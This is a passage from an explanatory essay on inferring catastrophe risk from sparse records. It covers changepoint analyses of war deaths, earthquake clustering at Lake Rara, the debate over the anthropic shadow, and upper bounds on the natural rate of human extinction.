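Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, included civil wars and other conflicts as well. They first tested various methods on simulated lists of 600 wars with one real change in the middle. Most methods failed to find exactly one change, and many combinations of settings produced more than ten false ones. Only about a third of the changes reported by the best method were within eight wars of the real one. That method also reported many changes when there were none, so the team compared its results with those of a more cautious method and was most confident in the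 dates that both found. In the real data, they found changes around 1910 and 1950, and others in the 1830s and in 1994.

### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of period to compare with the present. In Clauset's data, a large war began every 13 years after 1939 and every 10 years before 1914, which is hardly a difference given the uncertainty. The years in between were the exception. Fagan and colleagues found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of that period, so their result is better evidence for an end to the era of the world wars than for a decline in war since the nineteenth century.

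The studies also test different things. Clauset asked whether a constant process would often produce a similar calm somewhere in the record, while the Oslo team looked for the date at which the sizes of wars changed most. The second test can reject a constant process when the first does not. The result also depends on which part of the distribution the researchers examine. In slides for a University of Oslo talk, Hjort reported no significant change in the median size of wars, but a p-value of 0.022 for a change in the size that a quarter of wars exceed.

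Moving the boundary between the two periods from 1945 to just after 1950 makes the later period look more peaceful, because it puts the Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese civil war in the earlier one. As Fagan and colleagues recount, Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel tried both dates and found a significant decline for some definitions of a large war. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) notes that the idea of a long peace may be Eurocentric. Clauset suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and South-East Asia may have offset the calm among European powers.

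Researchers also disagree about whether to divide war deaths by world population, which grew almost fivefold between 1850 and 2000. Hjort found a significant decline in deaths per head. Pinker also uses this measure because it reflects an average person's risk of dying in a war. Clauset objects that using it assumes a war in Yemen would become more violent if Canada's population doubled. And if deaths per head fall only because the population grows, the decline isn't evidence that governments have become less willing to fight.

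Whether war appears to have become less deadly also depends on which deaths are counted. Historians commonly estimate that China's Taiping Rebellion killed about 20 million people in total, but the Correlates of War, the database Clauset used, lists only about 111,000 battle deaths for the later phase and gives no figure for the earlier phase, because it is unknown. Battle deaths may also fall for reasons unrelated to peace. *Is War Less Deadly?* mentions better battlefield medicine and changes in how armies fight. When soldiers survive wounds that would have been fatal in 1860, a war looks smaller when measured by battle deaths, even if it was fought just as fiercely.

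### What a test can miss when events are few

A test's statistical power is the probability that it detects a change that really happened. Power depends on the size of the change and the number of events, and it is low for large wars.

From 1823 to 1939 there were 19 large wars in 117 years, so at the same rate we would expect 10.4 in the following 64 years. A statistician who treats that rate as exactly known and tests for a fall at the usual 5% level would report a decline only if there were four or fewer large wars in those 64 years. The table shows how often this would happen for different true changes in the rate.

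| True fall in the rate after 1939 | Large wars expected in 64 years | Chance that the test reports a decline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.4 | 2% |
| One quarter | 7.8 | 11% |
| One half | 5.2 | 41% |
| Two thirds | 3.5 | 73% |
| Nine tenths | 1.0 | Over 99% |

If the true rate of large wars had halved, which would be a great achievement, this test would miss it more often than not. There were five large wars, just above the cut-off, so the result was not significant. That is good evidence against a fall of nine tenths but weak evidence against a fall of one half. Clauset similarly concludes that any change since the Second World War can't have been dramatic.

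Even with hundreds of events, a test can easily miss a real difference in risk. If a randomly scattered half of Clarke's squares had been twice as likely to be hit as the other half, his chi-squared test would have detected the difference only about a quarter of the time.

The same caution applies to studies of what prevents war. *Can trade and security alliance help reduce interstate war?* re-examined an earlier study of trade and military disputes, using wars instead, and found that trade and alliances had no significant effect. There may be no effect, but wars are much rarer than disputes, so there may also be too few of them to show one.

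It is more informative to compare how probable the record is under different hypotheses. Five large wars in 64 years are about 5.6 times as probable if the rate halved after 1939 as if it stayed at its average for 1823 to 1939. But if the baseline is the rate before 1914, five large wars are about 1.4 times as probable with no change as with a halving. The evidence for a decline therefore depends on whether the world wars should count as part of the normal rate.

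### Fifty earthquakes in the Himalaya

A small number of events can also appear to form a pattern when there isn't one. Many researchers have modelled large Himalayan earthquakes as roughly regular, on the theory that strain builds up, an earthquake releases it and the process starts again. If so, the risk should be relatively low in the years after a large earthquake and higher after a long quiet spell.

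Testing this requires a much longer record than people have kept. *Occurrence of major earthquakes is as stochastic as smaller ones* (Ghazoui, Grasso and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-metre core of mud from the bottom of Lake Rara in western Nepal, covering 6,000 years. Strong shaking makes sediment slide down the lake's slopes and settle in a distinct layer. The core contained 50 such layers, which the team attributes to earthquakes, mostly of magnitude 6.5 or more.

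The Lake Rara researchers measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between events divided by the average gap. It is zero for perfectly regular events, about one for events that occur at random (a Poisson process), and higher when events cluster. The value was 0.90, with an uncertainty of 0.09. This is close to random, and the researchers conclude that it rules out a regular cycle.

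There was some clustering within this mostly random pattern. The team averaged the rate of earthquakes before and after each earthquake in the record, then compared the result with 1,000 simulated records in which 50 events fell at random. After an earthquake, the rate stayed above the range expected by chance for about 150 years. Two earthquakes within 150 years of each other aren't necessarily connected, because the average gap was about 120 years, and even with random timing about 70% of gaps would be shorter than 150 years. The team may have missed some layers that formed soon after another, so the record may understate the clustering.

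Ghazoui and colleagues then compared earthquake records worldwide and found that those with fewer events tended to look more regular (the correlation between the number of events and the coefficient of variation was 0.59). Part of the reason is mathematical. For a Poisson process, the square of the coefficient averages n/(n + 1) over n gaps, which is 0.8 for a record with five events and 0.98 for one with fifty. Short records also vary widely by chance, so some will look very regular. In *Clustering Analysis of Seismicity in the Anatolian Region*, Zaccagnino, Telesca and colleagues (2023) found something similar in Turkey, where measured clustering increased with the number of earthquakes up to about 500 and then levelled off.

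Three or four disasters spaced about a century apart are therefore poor evidence of a hundred-year cycle, and no reason to think that another one is overdue. If the Himalayan result is right, the regular model is also dangerous just after a large earthquake, because it implies that people are safest then, when the risk is actually somewhat higher than usual.

### Aftershocks, contagion and deterrence

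Knowing how one event could cause another should change how we interpret their timing. On 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck south-eastern Turkey, and nine hours later a magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck nearby. If earthquakes that strong happened there independently about once a century, the chance of a second one within nine hours would be roughly 1 in 100,000. Seismologists also know that a rupture on one fault can shift stress onto others. Given this mechanism and the low probability of a coincidence, it would be unreasonable to treat the two earthquakes as independent.

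Just after a large earthquake, the estimated risk for the following days should rise sharply. But when estimating the long-run rate of separate disasters, an analyst should count a sequence of connected earthquakes as one event, or the estimate will be too high.

Contagion raises the same issue for epidemics and wars. An outbreak that spreads from one city to ten is one epidemic rather than ten independent ones. The First World War helped cause several later conflicts, including the Russian civil war, and Fagan and colleagues ask whether both world wars should count as parts of one larger conflict. If wars trigger one another, the ten large wars of 1914 to 1939 provide less evidence of a change than ten independent wars would. Triggering also produces longer violent periods and longer calms than a Poisson process with the same average rate, so tests that assume independence will too often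 indicate a change when none has occurred. In Hjort's analysis, a model whose rate varies over time fits the gaps between wars slightly better, which is a hint of such clustering.

Deterrence gives a reason to expect a decline in large wars even before counting them. Suppose one person thinks there is a 50% chance that nuclear weapons and alliances halved the rate of large wars, while another thinks the chance is only 10%. If both use 1823 to 1939 as the baseline, the five large wars since then should raise their probabilities to 85% and 39%. If they use the years before 1914 instead, the probabilities fall slightly, to about 43% and 8%. The conclusion therefore depends at least as much on how likely each person thought the effect was beforehand as on the number of wars.

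The calm since 1945 is evidence about how often great powers go to war, not about how deadly those wars would be. If deterrence halved the frequency of such wars but nuclear weapons made each one ten times as deadly, the expected number of deaths per year would be five times as high.

Mechanisms that reduce the risk of war can also stop working. Clauset lists changes that could make war more likely again, including the collapse of alliances, the slide of democracies into autocracy and the loss of economic ties. Anyone who believes that alliances, democracy and economic ties have kept the peace should raise their estimate of the risk as soon as these weaken, without waiting decades for enough wars to confirm the change.

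## Does our own survival make past catastrophes look too rare?

No one's own history can include a catastrophe that killed everyone, because no one would have survived to observe it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that historical records therefore understate the risk of such catastrophes. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that no one could observe. If they are right, estimates based on past asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions are too low, perhaps by a large factor. The index of Indian companies has a similar problem, except that here the analyst is one of the survivors.

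### The argument for a correction

The simplest version, which Ćirković (2007) first set out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, concerns one period of time and one possible catastrophe. Let P be the chance that the catastrophe happens during the period, and Q the chance that humanity survives if it does. There are two ways for people to exist at the end of the period. Either no catastrophe happened, which has a probability of 1 − P, or one happened and humanity survived it, which has a probability of PQ. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the survivors have a catastrophe in their past is

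PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

This is lower than P if the catastrophe has any chance of killing everyone. Dividing P by it gives the size of the supposed underestimate, which the 2010 paper calls the overconfidence parameter:

η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q.

The paper's example is an eruption on the scale of Toba, a supervolcano in Sumatra that erupted about 74,000 years ago. According to one speculative hypothesis, that eruption left only about 1,000 people alive. If such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it, then out of 1,000 planets like ours, 500 would have no eruption, and people would survive on 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 planets that still have people, or one in eleven, would have an eruption in their past, while the true chance of an eruption is one in two, which is 5.5 times as high.

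| Chance that humanity survives the catastrophe | η if P is 50% | η if P is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.06 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 5.5 | 9.9 |
| 1% | 50.5 | 99 |

As Q approaches zero, η grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't be used to reliably estimate the risk of events that would certainly kill everyone. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) made a similar point in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*. The 2010 paper uses this point against the argument by the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees that particle colliders are safe because cosmic rays with much greater energy have struck the Earth and the Moon for billions of years without destroying them.

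The correction is small for most of the disasters discussed so far, because they were unlikely to kill everyone. Even if one in ten uses of nuclear weapons led to human extinction, accepting the argument in full would raise the rule-of-three upper bound only from 3.7% to 4.1% a year. The difference would be smaller still for famines. The argument matters for events that would probably cause extinction, such as giant impacts.

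### Looking for the shadow in impact craters

Ćirković and colleagues looked for the effect in the Earth Impact Database, a list of known craters, by plotting each crater's size against its age. A very large recent impact would have killed our ancestors or stopped them from evolving, so if the argument is right, the plot should show no very large recent craters, though it could show equally large older ones. They found no very large recent craters. The clearest outlier is Chicxulub in Mexico, the 65-million-year-old crater from the impact that probably killed the dinosaurs.

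This is weak evidence, as readers pointed out in the comments on a forum post about the paper, *Anthropic shadow, or the dark dusk of disaster*. The corner of the plot for large, old craters contains only two points. If large impacts happen at random, there is a one in four chance that two of them both fall in the older half of the record. One reader replotted the database and found a crater in the supposedly empty corner. The same reader saw a faint decline in crater sizes since Chicxulub, but the decline depended mostly on the three largest craters.

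The Moon and Mars offer a better comparison, since no observer's existence depended on how often asteroids hit them. If selection had left a large gap in the Earth's record, that record should show fewer large recent impacts than theirs, after allowing for erosion and for differences in size and gravity. One commenter believed there was no such discrepancy but had no study to cite. According to the 2010 paper, the comparison is impractical because scientists could not yet date enough lunar craters precisely, and most of the large ones come from an unusually violent period about 3.9 billion years ago.

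Even a clear gap would not settle the dispute. Critics of the argument agree that survivors' histories contain fewer deadly catastrophes than the true rate would suggest, but they deny that survivors should therefore raise their estimates of that rate.

### A volcano, a dog and a Martian

The philosopher Teruji Thomas gives the fullest version of this reply in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). Thomas starts from the principle that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have. Whether we could have had different evidence does not matter in itself.

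In Thomas's main case, Supervolcano, an eruption occurs with chance P before each generation on Earth, and life survives each eruption with a known chance Q. Jack, who belongs to the nth generation, learns from the geological record that eruptions preceded a fraction f of the generations so far, and he wants to estimate P. According to the shadow argument, f is probably much too low as an estimate of P. Thomas thinks that if n is large, Jack should be confident that P is close to f. He defends this by starting with an ordinary coin and changing one feature at a time.

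Jacob wants to know how biased a coin is. He flips it many times, and a fraction f of the flips come up heads, so he concludes that the chance of heads is close to f. In the case called Barking Dog, his dog Gemma watches, and each time the coin lands heads there is a known chance that she barks. She never does. Because Jacob has counted the heads, he can learn nothing more about the coin from her silence. If he hadn't counted them, her silence would suggest unusually few heads, since more heads would have made a bark more likely. But if he knows there were ten, and she stays silent after each with a chance of q, the chance of no barking is q^10, whatever the bias of the coin.

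In the next case, Jill lives on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, and studies the Earth. Eruptions correspond to heads, and a fatal eruption corresponds to a bark. Jill finds that eruptions happened with frequency f and that none was fatal. Her existence did not depend on the eruptions, so she has no reason under the shadow argument to correct the frequency. She should conclude, as Jacob did, that P is close to f.

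A fatal eruption would have prevented Jack from existing, but not Jill. Thomas argues that this makes no difference to Jack's evidence. Both can know the full history of both planets, including that Jack is the nth Earthling and Jill the nth Martian, and both can know that they are one of these two people. The main thing Jack knows that Jill doesn't is "I am Jack". Given only the evidence they share, Jack could be either person, and the natural view is that the two are equally likely whatever the chance of an eruption. Learning which one he is therefore gives him no evidence about that chance, so he should trust the observed frequency of eruptions if Jill should.

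Jack, like Jill, can't know without looking whether there were fatal eruptions. He needs evidence that he is on Earth and that the nth generation exists there, and before he had that evidence, he might have been Jill.

### How the two effects cancel

The figure of 5.5 comes from a correct calculation in the 2010 paper, but that calculation answers a different question from Jack's. It shows what survivors would typically find in their past if the chance were one in two. Jack already knows what is in his past and wants to work out the chance, so he has to compare how well different values of P explain all of his evidence, including the survival of life on Earth.

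Suppose Jack's record has one eruption in eleven generations, and life had a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. He compares two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption before each generation, that it is one in two and that it is one in eleven.

1. The chance that life survives eleven generations is (1 − 0.9P)^11. This is 0.14% if P is one in two and 39% if P is one in eleven. Survival therefore favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1.
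2. Among planets where life survived, the chance of exactly one eruption is 39% if P is one in two, because the survivors are mostly from planets that had few eruptions. It is only 10% if P is one in eleven. This part of the evidence favours the higher chance by 3.9 to 1.
3. Together, they favour the lower chance by 281/3.9, or 72 to 1.

Jack would also get 72 to 1 if he ignored survival and treated the eruptions as one head in eleven coin flips, because the two effects cancel exactly. The shadow argument uses the second step but leaves out the first. Thomas describes this as a form of base-rate neglect, like judging a medical test result without considering how common the disease is.

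### The 2010 paper's own model of several disasters

Ćirković and colleagues also sketch a model with several possible disasters, and the same cancellation appears in it. There are N periods, each with a chance α of a disaster, and each disaster has a chance β of killing everyone. The probability that observers exist at the end and find k disasters in their past is

[N! / (k!(N − k)!)] × α^k (1 − α)^(N−k) × (1 − β)^k.

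The part containing α is the ordinary formula for k events in N trials. The part containing β is separate. If the priors for α and β are independent, as they are in the paper, the posterior for α is therefore the same however lethal the disasters are. (The paper prints the constant in its formula for the joint posterior upside down, but this does not affect the shape.)

With the paper's flat priors, the average estimate of α is (k + 1)/(N + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession. The average estimate of β is 1/(k + 2). The table applies these formulas to eleven periods.

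| Disasters in eleven periods | Estimated chance of a disaster in the next period | Estimated chance that a disaster kills everyone | Chance of a fatal disaster in the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.7% | 50% | 3.8% |
| 1 | 15% | 33% | 5.1% |
| 3 | 31% | 20% | 6.2% |
| 5 | 46% | 14% | 6.6% |

Surviving more disasters raises their estimated rate but lowers their estimated lethality, so the estimated chance of a fatal disaster changes much less than either. With no disasters on record, the estimated lethality stays at its starting value of 50% because there are no outcomes to learn from.

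The separation fails if the priors on frequency and severity are linked. For example, someone might think that volcanoes that erupt often tend to have smaller eruptions. Surviving several eruptions would then suggest that they are mild, and therefore frequent. A Martian with the same beliefs about volcanoes would draw the same conclusion, so this is not an effect of the anthropic shadow.

### Is our existence evidence?

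Defenders of the anthropic shadow can reply that our survival should not count as evidence, because we could never have observed anything else. On this view, our existence is taken as given, and only the second step of Jack's calculation is legitimate.

Thomas illustrates the choice with David, who studies ten people aged 100, all on a Mediterranean diet, and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. If David went looking for centenarians, their survival is not evidence about the diet, since he would have found centenarians even if the diet were unhealthy. If he had picked ten people at random when they were young and they had all lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. The shadow argument treats humanity like the first group, as if something had searched for a species that survived.

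*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post by Toby Crisford, gives a more striking example. You pick at random between a gun that fires 999 times out of 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, point it at your own head, pull the trigger and survive. If survival is not evidence, you are still equally likely to be holding either gun, so if you have to play again, you should accept a small reward to switch. But a player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50% chance of surviving both rounds, compared with about 0.1% for one who plans to switch. A theory of evidence that recommends switching would be hard to defend.

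Jonas Moss defended the shadow in the comments on Crisford's post, arguing that we should calculate only with the possibilities we could live to see, and that surviving one round therefore gives no information about the gun. Moss later conceded that this means treating our existence as certain when we learn from the past but as uncertain when we decide what to do next, which looks incoherent, and no longer endorsed the original defence. Moss remained uncomfortable with the idea that we could have observed our own non-existence.

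Will Howard made another attempt in response to Thomas's paper, in the comments on a forum post by Rose (2024) also titled *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He imagined a game in which players repeatedly draw a ball from a jar, and a red ball kills them. After many rounds, the survivors must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% chance of death. None of them has seen a red ball, so anyone who trusts the record will draw again, even if the jar is dangerous. Howard objected that a rule that leads to the same choice whether or not the jar is dangerous must be irrational.

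The answer depends on how many players with each kind of jar survive to make the choice. Suppose 1,000 players have jars with 20% red balls and another 1,000 have jars with 1%. After twenty draws, about 12 players from the first group and 818 from the second are still alive. The record misleads the 12, but on average a survivor who draws again has a 1.3% chance of dying, well below the 10% chance from taking the alternative. Howard wrote a simulation, found that ordinary Bayesian reasoning gave the best strategy, and withdrew the objection.

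Howard's worry is partly right, because everyone who survives a dangerous jar will underestimate the danger. But nearly all survivors have safe jars, and a survivor does not know which kind they have. People outside philosophy have also argued that observers need no special treatment here. Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, holds that the same reasoning applies to anything that has been through an uncertain selection, whether or not it can observe.

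### Which observer are you?

Thomas's argument still has a complication in the step from the coin to Mars. Unlike most coin flips, eruptions affect the number of people who exist, and some theories of how to reason about one's own place in the world give weight to that number.

Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random member of a group of observers, called the reference class, within whichever world is real. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence is evidence for worlds with more observers. Jessica Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, explains them as two ways of drawing an observer at random. Under self-sampling, you first draw a world according to its prior probability and then draw an observer from it. Under self-indication, doubling the number of observers in a world also doubles its weight in the first draw.

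Self-sampling and self-indication can disagree sharply. Suppose the total number of humans will be either a billion or a trillion, with equal prior probability, and you find that you are among the first billion. Under self-sampling, your exact place in the birth order is 1,000 times as likely if the total is a billion, so you should be almost certain that humanity will end early. This is the doomsday argument. Under self-indication, you start out considering the larger population 1,000 times as likely, which cancels the effect and leaves the odds even.

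The self-sampling and self-indication assumptions both have consequences that many people reject. Self-sampling leads to the doomsday argument and depends on the choice of reference class. Self-indication favours theories that predict an enormous population, however little other evidence there is for them.

However, neither assumption produces the shadow in the simplest case. Taylor imagines a single inhabited planet where a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of causing extinction, with both equally likely beforehand. A billion people live before the cold war and, if humanity survives, another billion live after it. Under either assumption, someone who finds that they live after it should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1, the ratio of the two chances of survival (90% and 1%).

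Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's objection that most nuclear wars would leave survivors, who would rebuild. If the risk of war were high, a typical observer would therefore probably live after at least one nuclear war and find evidence of it. We find no such evidence, and selection does not easily explain why.

With many inhabited planets, the two assumptions no longer give the same answer. Trammell and Lukas Finnveden worked through an example in the discussion of Rose's post. There are at most two periods, with equal numbers of people living in each. The risk of extinction after the first period is the same on every planet, either one in two or one in ten, and both are equally likely beforehand. The table gives the probability that someone in the second period should assign to the higher risk. The last two rows extend the calculation to a very large number of planets.

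| Assumption | Probability of the higher risk |
|---|---|
| Self-indication, any number of planets | 36% |
| Self-sampling, one planet | 36% |
| Self-sampling, two planets | 39% |
| Self-sampling, very many planets | 41% |
| Self-sampling, very many planets, counting only people in the second period | 50% |

Only the last row is a full anthropic shadow, in which survival makes no difference to the estimate. The figures of 39% and 41% are slightly higher than 36%, which Trammell traces to the doomsday argument. With very many planets, someone in the first period would already assign a 56% probability to the higher risk, because a larger share of all observers live early if the risk is high. Surviving to the second period still lowers that probability to 41%.

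To get the full shadow, you have to treat yourself as a random member of a group that contains only people at the same stage of history. Crisford considers this choice arbitrary and hard to define outside a simple example. The group could contain observers who live 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, or those who live 100,000 years after their ancestors began to speak. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that this version might be no stranger than other puzzles about observers. Trammell replied that he knew of nobody who had argued for such a principle, and that he expected it to have odder consequences than the other two.

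Thomas avoids choosing between the two assumptions by relying on the rule that, when we know the chance of an event, we should normally give it that probability. Thomas thinks we should keep this rule even if it gives awkward results for someone who does not know who, where or when they are. Otherwise we could not estimate a coin's bias without first asking how the flips might affect the future population. A reader who rejects this step can still accept the comparison between Jack and Jill, but both of their estimates might then differ from the observed frequency by the same amount.

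In the most recent treatment, *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) also count existence as evidence. They multiply the probability that an observer with your exact memories exists by the probability of selecting that observer from everyone in the reference class. They compare this to a program that simulates a universe, then returns the details of one observer at random or reports that there are none. They argue that the choice of reference class does not affect the substantive conclusions as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class limited to people who survived to the same stage would seem to fail that condition, because it leaves out everyone whose numbers could help distinguish a high risk from a low one.

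### Earth's risk and the risk on other planets

Alexander also raised a harder objection. Most planets cannot support life, yet we live on one that can. We do not conclude from this that most planets are habitable, because observers can only live on habitable ones. Alexander asked why we should treat the absence of catastrophes differently.

Trammell answers that Earth's history is good evidence about Earth, though poor evidence about other planets. In the game with the jars, half of all players had dangerous jars, but only 12 of the 830 survivors did. A survivor would therefore be right to think their own jar was probably safe, but badly wrong to assume that everyone had been given a safe jar.

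Ćirković's 2007 paper was mainly about other planets. It criticised the claim that Earth is rare because its catastrophes were just severe enough to help intelligent life evolve without wiping it out. Selection is a serious problem for that claim, since any observers will find that their own planet's catastrophes allowed them to evolve. But the risk to humanity depends on conditions on and around the Earth, the one planet whose record we have.

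### What remains when there are few events

If Thomas is right, Jack doesn't need to multiply his estimate by 5.5, but his estimate is still very uncertain. Thomas says that Jack should be confident that P is close to f only if the record is long. With one eruption in eleven generations, the usual 95% interval for P runs from 0.2% to 41%, so the top is about 180 times the bottom. The interval would be just as wide for a harmless event with the same record.

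With no fatal eruptions on record, the observed frequency is zero, which is probably too low. Thomas points out that the observed frequency of heads is also probably too low when a coin has landed tails 1,000 times in a row. The remedy is the same as for nuclear war, which is to use a prior or an upper bound. Adding a separate correction for our having survived would correct for the same ignorance twice.

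The dispute matters less where there is evidence from outside our own history. In their 2010 paper, Ćirković and colleagues acknowledge that astronomers now learn more about the danger of impacts by searching for asteroids near the Earth than by counting craters, and can estimate the rate of nearby supernovae partly from explosions in other galaxies. The geological record is much harder to replace for supervolcanoes, which the paper describes as perhaps the best example of a global catastrophe that originates on Earth.

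## What does humanity's long survival show about the risk of extinction?

*Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, as Thomas argues, a record that long should put an upper limit on plausible estimates of extinction risk, just as the 81 years since Nagasaki do for nuclear war. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall calculated this limit for all natural causes combined, including undiscovered ones. They also tested whether the record could mislead us because only survivors can examine it.

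### From 200,000 years to a bound

The estimate assumes a constant chance of extinction each year, which fits the fossil histories of many groups of species reasonably well. If the annual rate is λ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt), the same formula as for years without a nuclear war. At an annual risk of 1 in a million, a species has an 82% chance of lasting 200,000 years. At 1 in 100,000 the chance is 14%, and at 1 in 10,000 it is about 1 in 485 million.

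Snyder-Beattie and colleagues compare each possible extinction rate with a very low one, 1 in 100 million a year, at which humanity would almost certainly survive for 200,000 years. A rate's relative likelihood is the probability of surviving that long at that rate divided by the probability at the very low one. At 1 in 87,000 a year, the relative likelihood is one tenth. At 1 in 14,000, it is one in a million, about the chance of getting twenty heads in a row from a fair coin. They conclude that the natural extinction risk is probably below 1 in 87,000 a year and almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. Over a century, those rates are about 0.1% and 0.7%.

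The bounds get tighter if the record starts earlier.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Annual risk with a relative likelihood of one tenth | Annual risk with a relative likelihood of one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils in Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Early modern human fossils in Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
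| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

Using the figures for the whole genus to estimate our own species' risk requires an extra assumption, because several species of *Homo* lived at the same time for much of those two million years, and the genus could survive the loss of one. Its survival is therefore better evidence about the chance of every human species dying out than about the chance of any particular one doing so. Only one species remains today, although it is far more numerous and widespread than its ancestors were.

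### Why a relative likelihood is not a posterior probability

The posterior probability that the annual risk is 1 in 87,000 or higher depends on the prior as well as the likelihood, so a relative likelihood of one tenth does not mean that this probability is 10%. If the prior treats all annual rates as equally likely, the posterior probability is 10%, which happens to match the relative likelihood. If the prior instead gives equal weight to each tenfold range between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10,000, the posterior probability is only about 0.6%.

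The posterior estimate can also be much higher. Thomas notes that someone whose prior strongly favoured high rates could still believe in them after accounting for the record. If they first thought a rate of 1 in 87,000 was a thousand times as likely as 1 in 100 million, they should still think it a hundred times as likely. The stricter bound depends much less on the prior, because only someone who initially favoured 1 in 14,000 by more than a million to one would still favour it now.

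Neither bound is a best estimate. Laplace's rule, applied to 200,000 years without extinction, gives about 1 in 200,000 for the next year.

### How long it takes to become an observer

If a species needs a long time to develop language, writing and science before it can date fossils, then every species that dates its own fossils will find that it has already survived a long time, however dangerous its surroundings. To see how much this could weaken their bounds, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculated the chance that a species lasts more than 200,000 years, given that it lasts long enough to produce observers. They tried four models of how observers arise.

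In the simplest model, observers arise through a single chance event, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. If the event has a constant rate of θ per year, the adjusted likelihood is

(1 + λ/θ) × e^(−λt) − (λ/θ) × e^(−(λ+θ)t).

When observers usually appear quickly, θ is large and the formula reduces to e^(−λt), so no correction is necessary. If observers take 20,000 years to appear on average, the bound of 1 in 87,000 weakens to 1 in 79,000, and if they take 200,000 years, to 1 in 58,000. If the average wait were billions of years, the bound would weaken only to 1 in 51,000, a factor of 1.7, and the stricter bound would weaken from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

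The correction is limited because, in a dangerous world, only species that develop observers early develop them at all. Suppose species typically die out after 1,000 years, while observers take a million years on average to appear. Very few species will ever produce observers, and those that do will take only about 1,000 years, because hardly any species lasts longer. Those observers will find that their species has a short history, so a history of 200,000 years is still strong evidence against such a high risk. As θ, the rate at which observers appear, approaches zero, the adjusted likelihood approaches (1 + λt) × e^(−λt), where λ is the extinction rate. This is the Poisson probability of at most one extinction in t years. At worst, then, the correction has the same effect as adding one extinction to a record that has none.

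Two of the other models make early observers less likely. In one, the chance of the decisive event rises over time, perhaps because a larger population speeds up cultural change. In the other, several events must happen in sequence, such as the development of tools and then language. With two steps, observers in the same dangerous world would typically find a history of about 2,000 years instead of 1,000, which is still very short. The bias becomes severe only with many steps or a very steep rise.

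In the fourth model, becoming an observer takes a fixed time, τ, and chance plays no part. The adjusted likelihood is then

e^(−λ(t−τ)),

so only the years after τ count as evidence. If τ is 190,000 years, the remaining 10,000 years give bounds of only 1 in 4,300 and 1 in 720. If it is the full 200,000 years, the likelihood is 1 for every rate. Every species able to examine its past must have survived that long, in safe and dangerous worlds alike, so on this reasoning survival reveals nothing about the risk.

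Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think a fixed time is implausible. If the risk were 1 in 10,000 a year, a species would have about a 1 in 485 million chance of lasting 200,000 years (they print 1 in 200 million). They argue that anyone who accepts that much luck in survival should not rule out an equally lucky early start for science. They make a similar case against a steeply rising chance. A species with a risk of 1 in 14,000 a year would expect a 200,000-year history only if the chance rose so steeply that fewer than one in a trillion of the species that became observers did so within 10,000 years.

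The archaeological evidence is weaker. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but there are signs of it in Africa as early as 164,000 years ago. This shows that some groups developed much faster than others, but a group that makes art is still far from being able to date fossils. Science may also have had to wait for farming, and farming for the stable, warm climate of the past 10,000 years or so. If every group had to wait for the right climate, the time needed to develop science would be close to fixed. But an earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 115,000 years ago, so the wait could have been shorter.

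### Did the record need correcting?

Thomas argues that all four models answer the wrong question. Like the shadow argument, they take it as given that humans became observers, instead of counting it as evidence of a low risk. We also know something more specific, namely that humans became observers within the first 200,000 years and are still alive. The probability of all this evidence at a given rate is

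P(observers appear within t years, if the species survives) × e^(−λt).

The first factor doesn't depend on the extinction rate, so it cancels when we compare two rates. That leaves the original likelihood, so the original bounds need no correction.

The difference is clearest in the fixed-time model, here with observers always taking exactly 200,000 years to appear. The chance that a species ever produces observers is 1 in 485 million if the annual risk of extinction is 1 in 10,000, and 82% if it is one in a million. The existence of human scientists therefore favours the lower risk by about 400 million to one. The adjusted likelihood leaves out this evidence and treats the two risks as equally well supported. Thomas points out that we could discover only through biology and archaeology that observers need so much time, and that this discovery would be good evidence that our ancestors had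 been fairly safe.

This reply, like the 2019 models, assumes that how long observers take to evolve is independent of the extinction rate. If violent climate swings both killed off species and sped up the evolution of intelligence, the first factor would no longer cancel. Even for someone who rejects Thomas's view of evidence altogether, the bounds would change much only if they also accepted that observers take a nearly fixed time to evolve.

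### The Earth's late formation

A similar dispute arose over disasters that could destroy the whole planet. Fears that a particle collider at Brookhaven in New York State might cause one had already led physicists to write a detailed safety report. In 2005, *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* set out to put an upper limit on the rate of such disasters without relying on our own survival. Some are easy to check for on other planets. If particles from space could turn a planet into a black hole or a lump of exotic matter, we might expect this to have happened to another planet in the solar system, but it has not happened to any of them.

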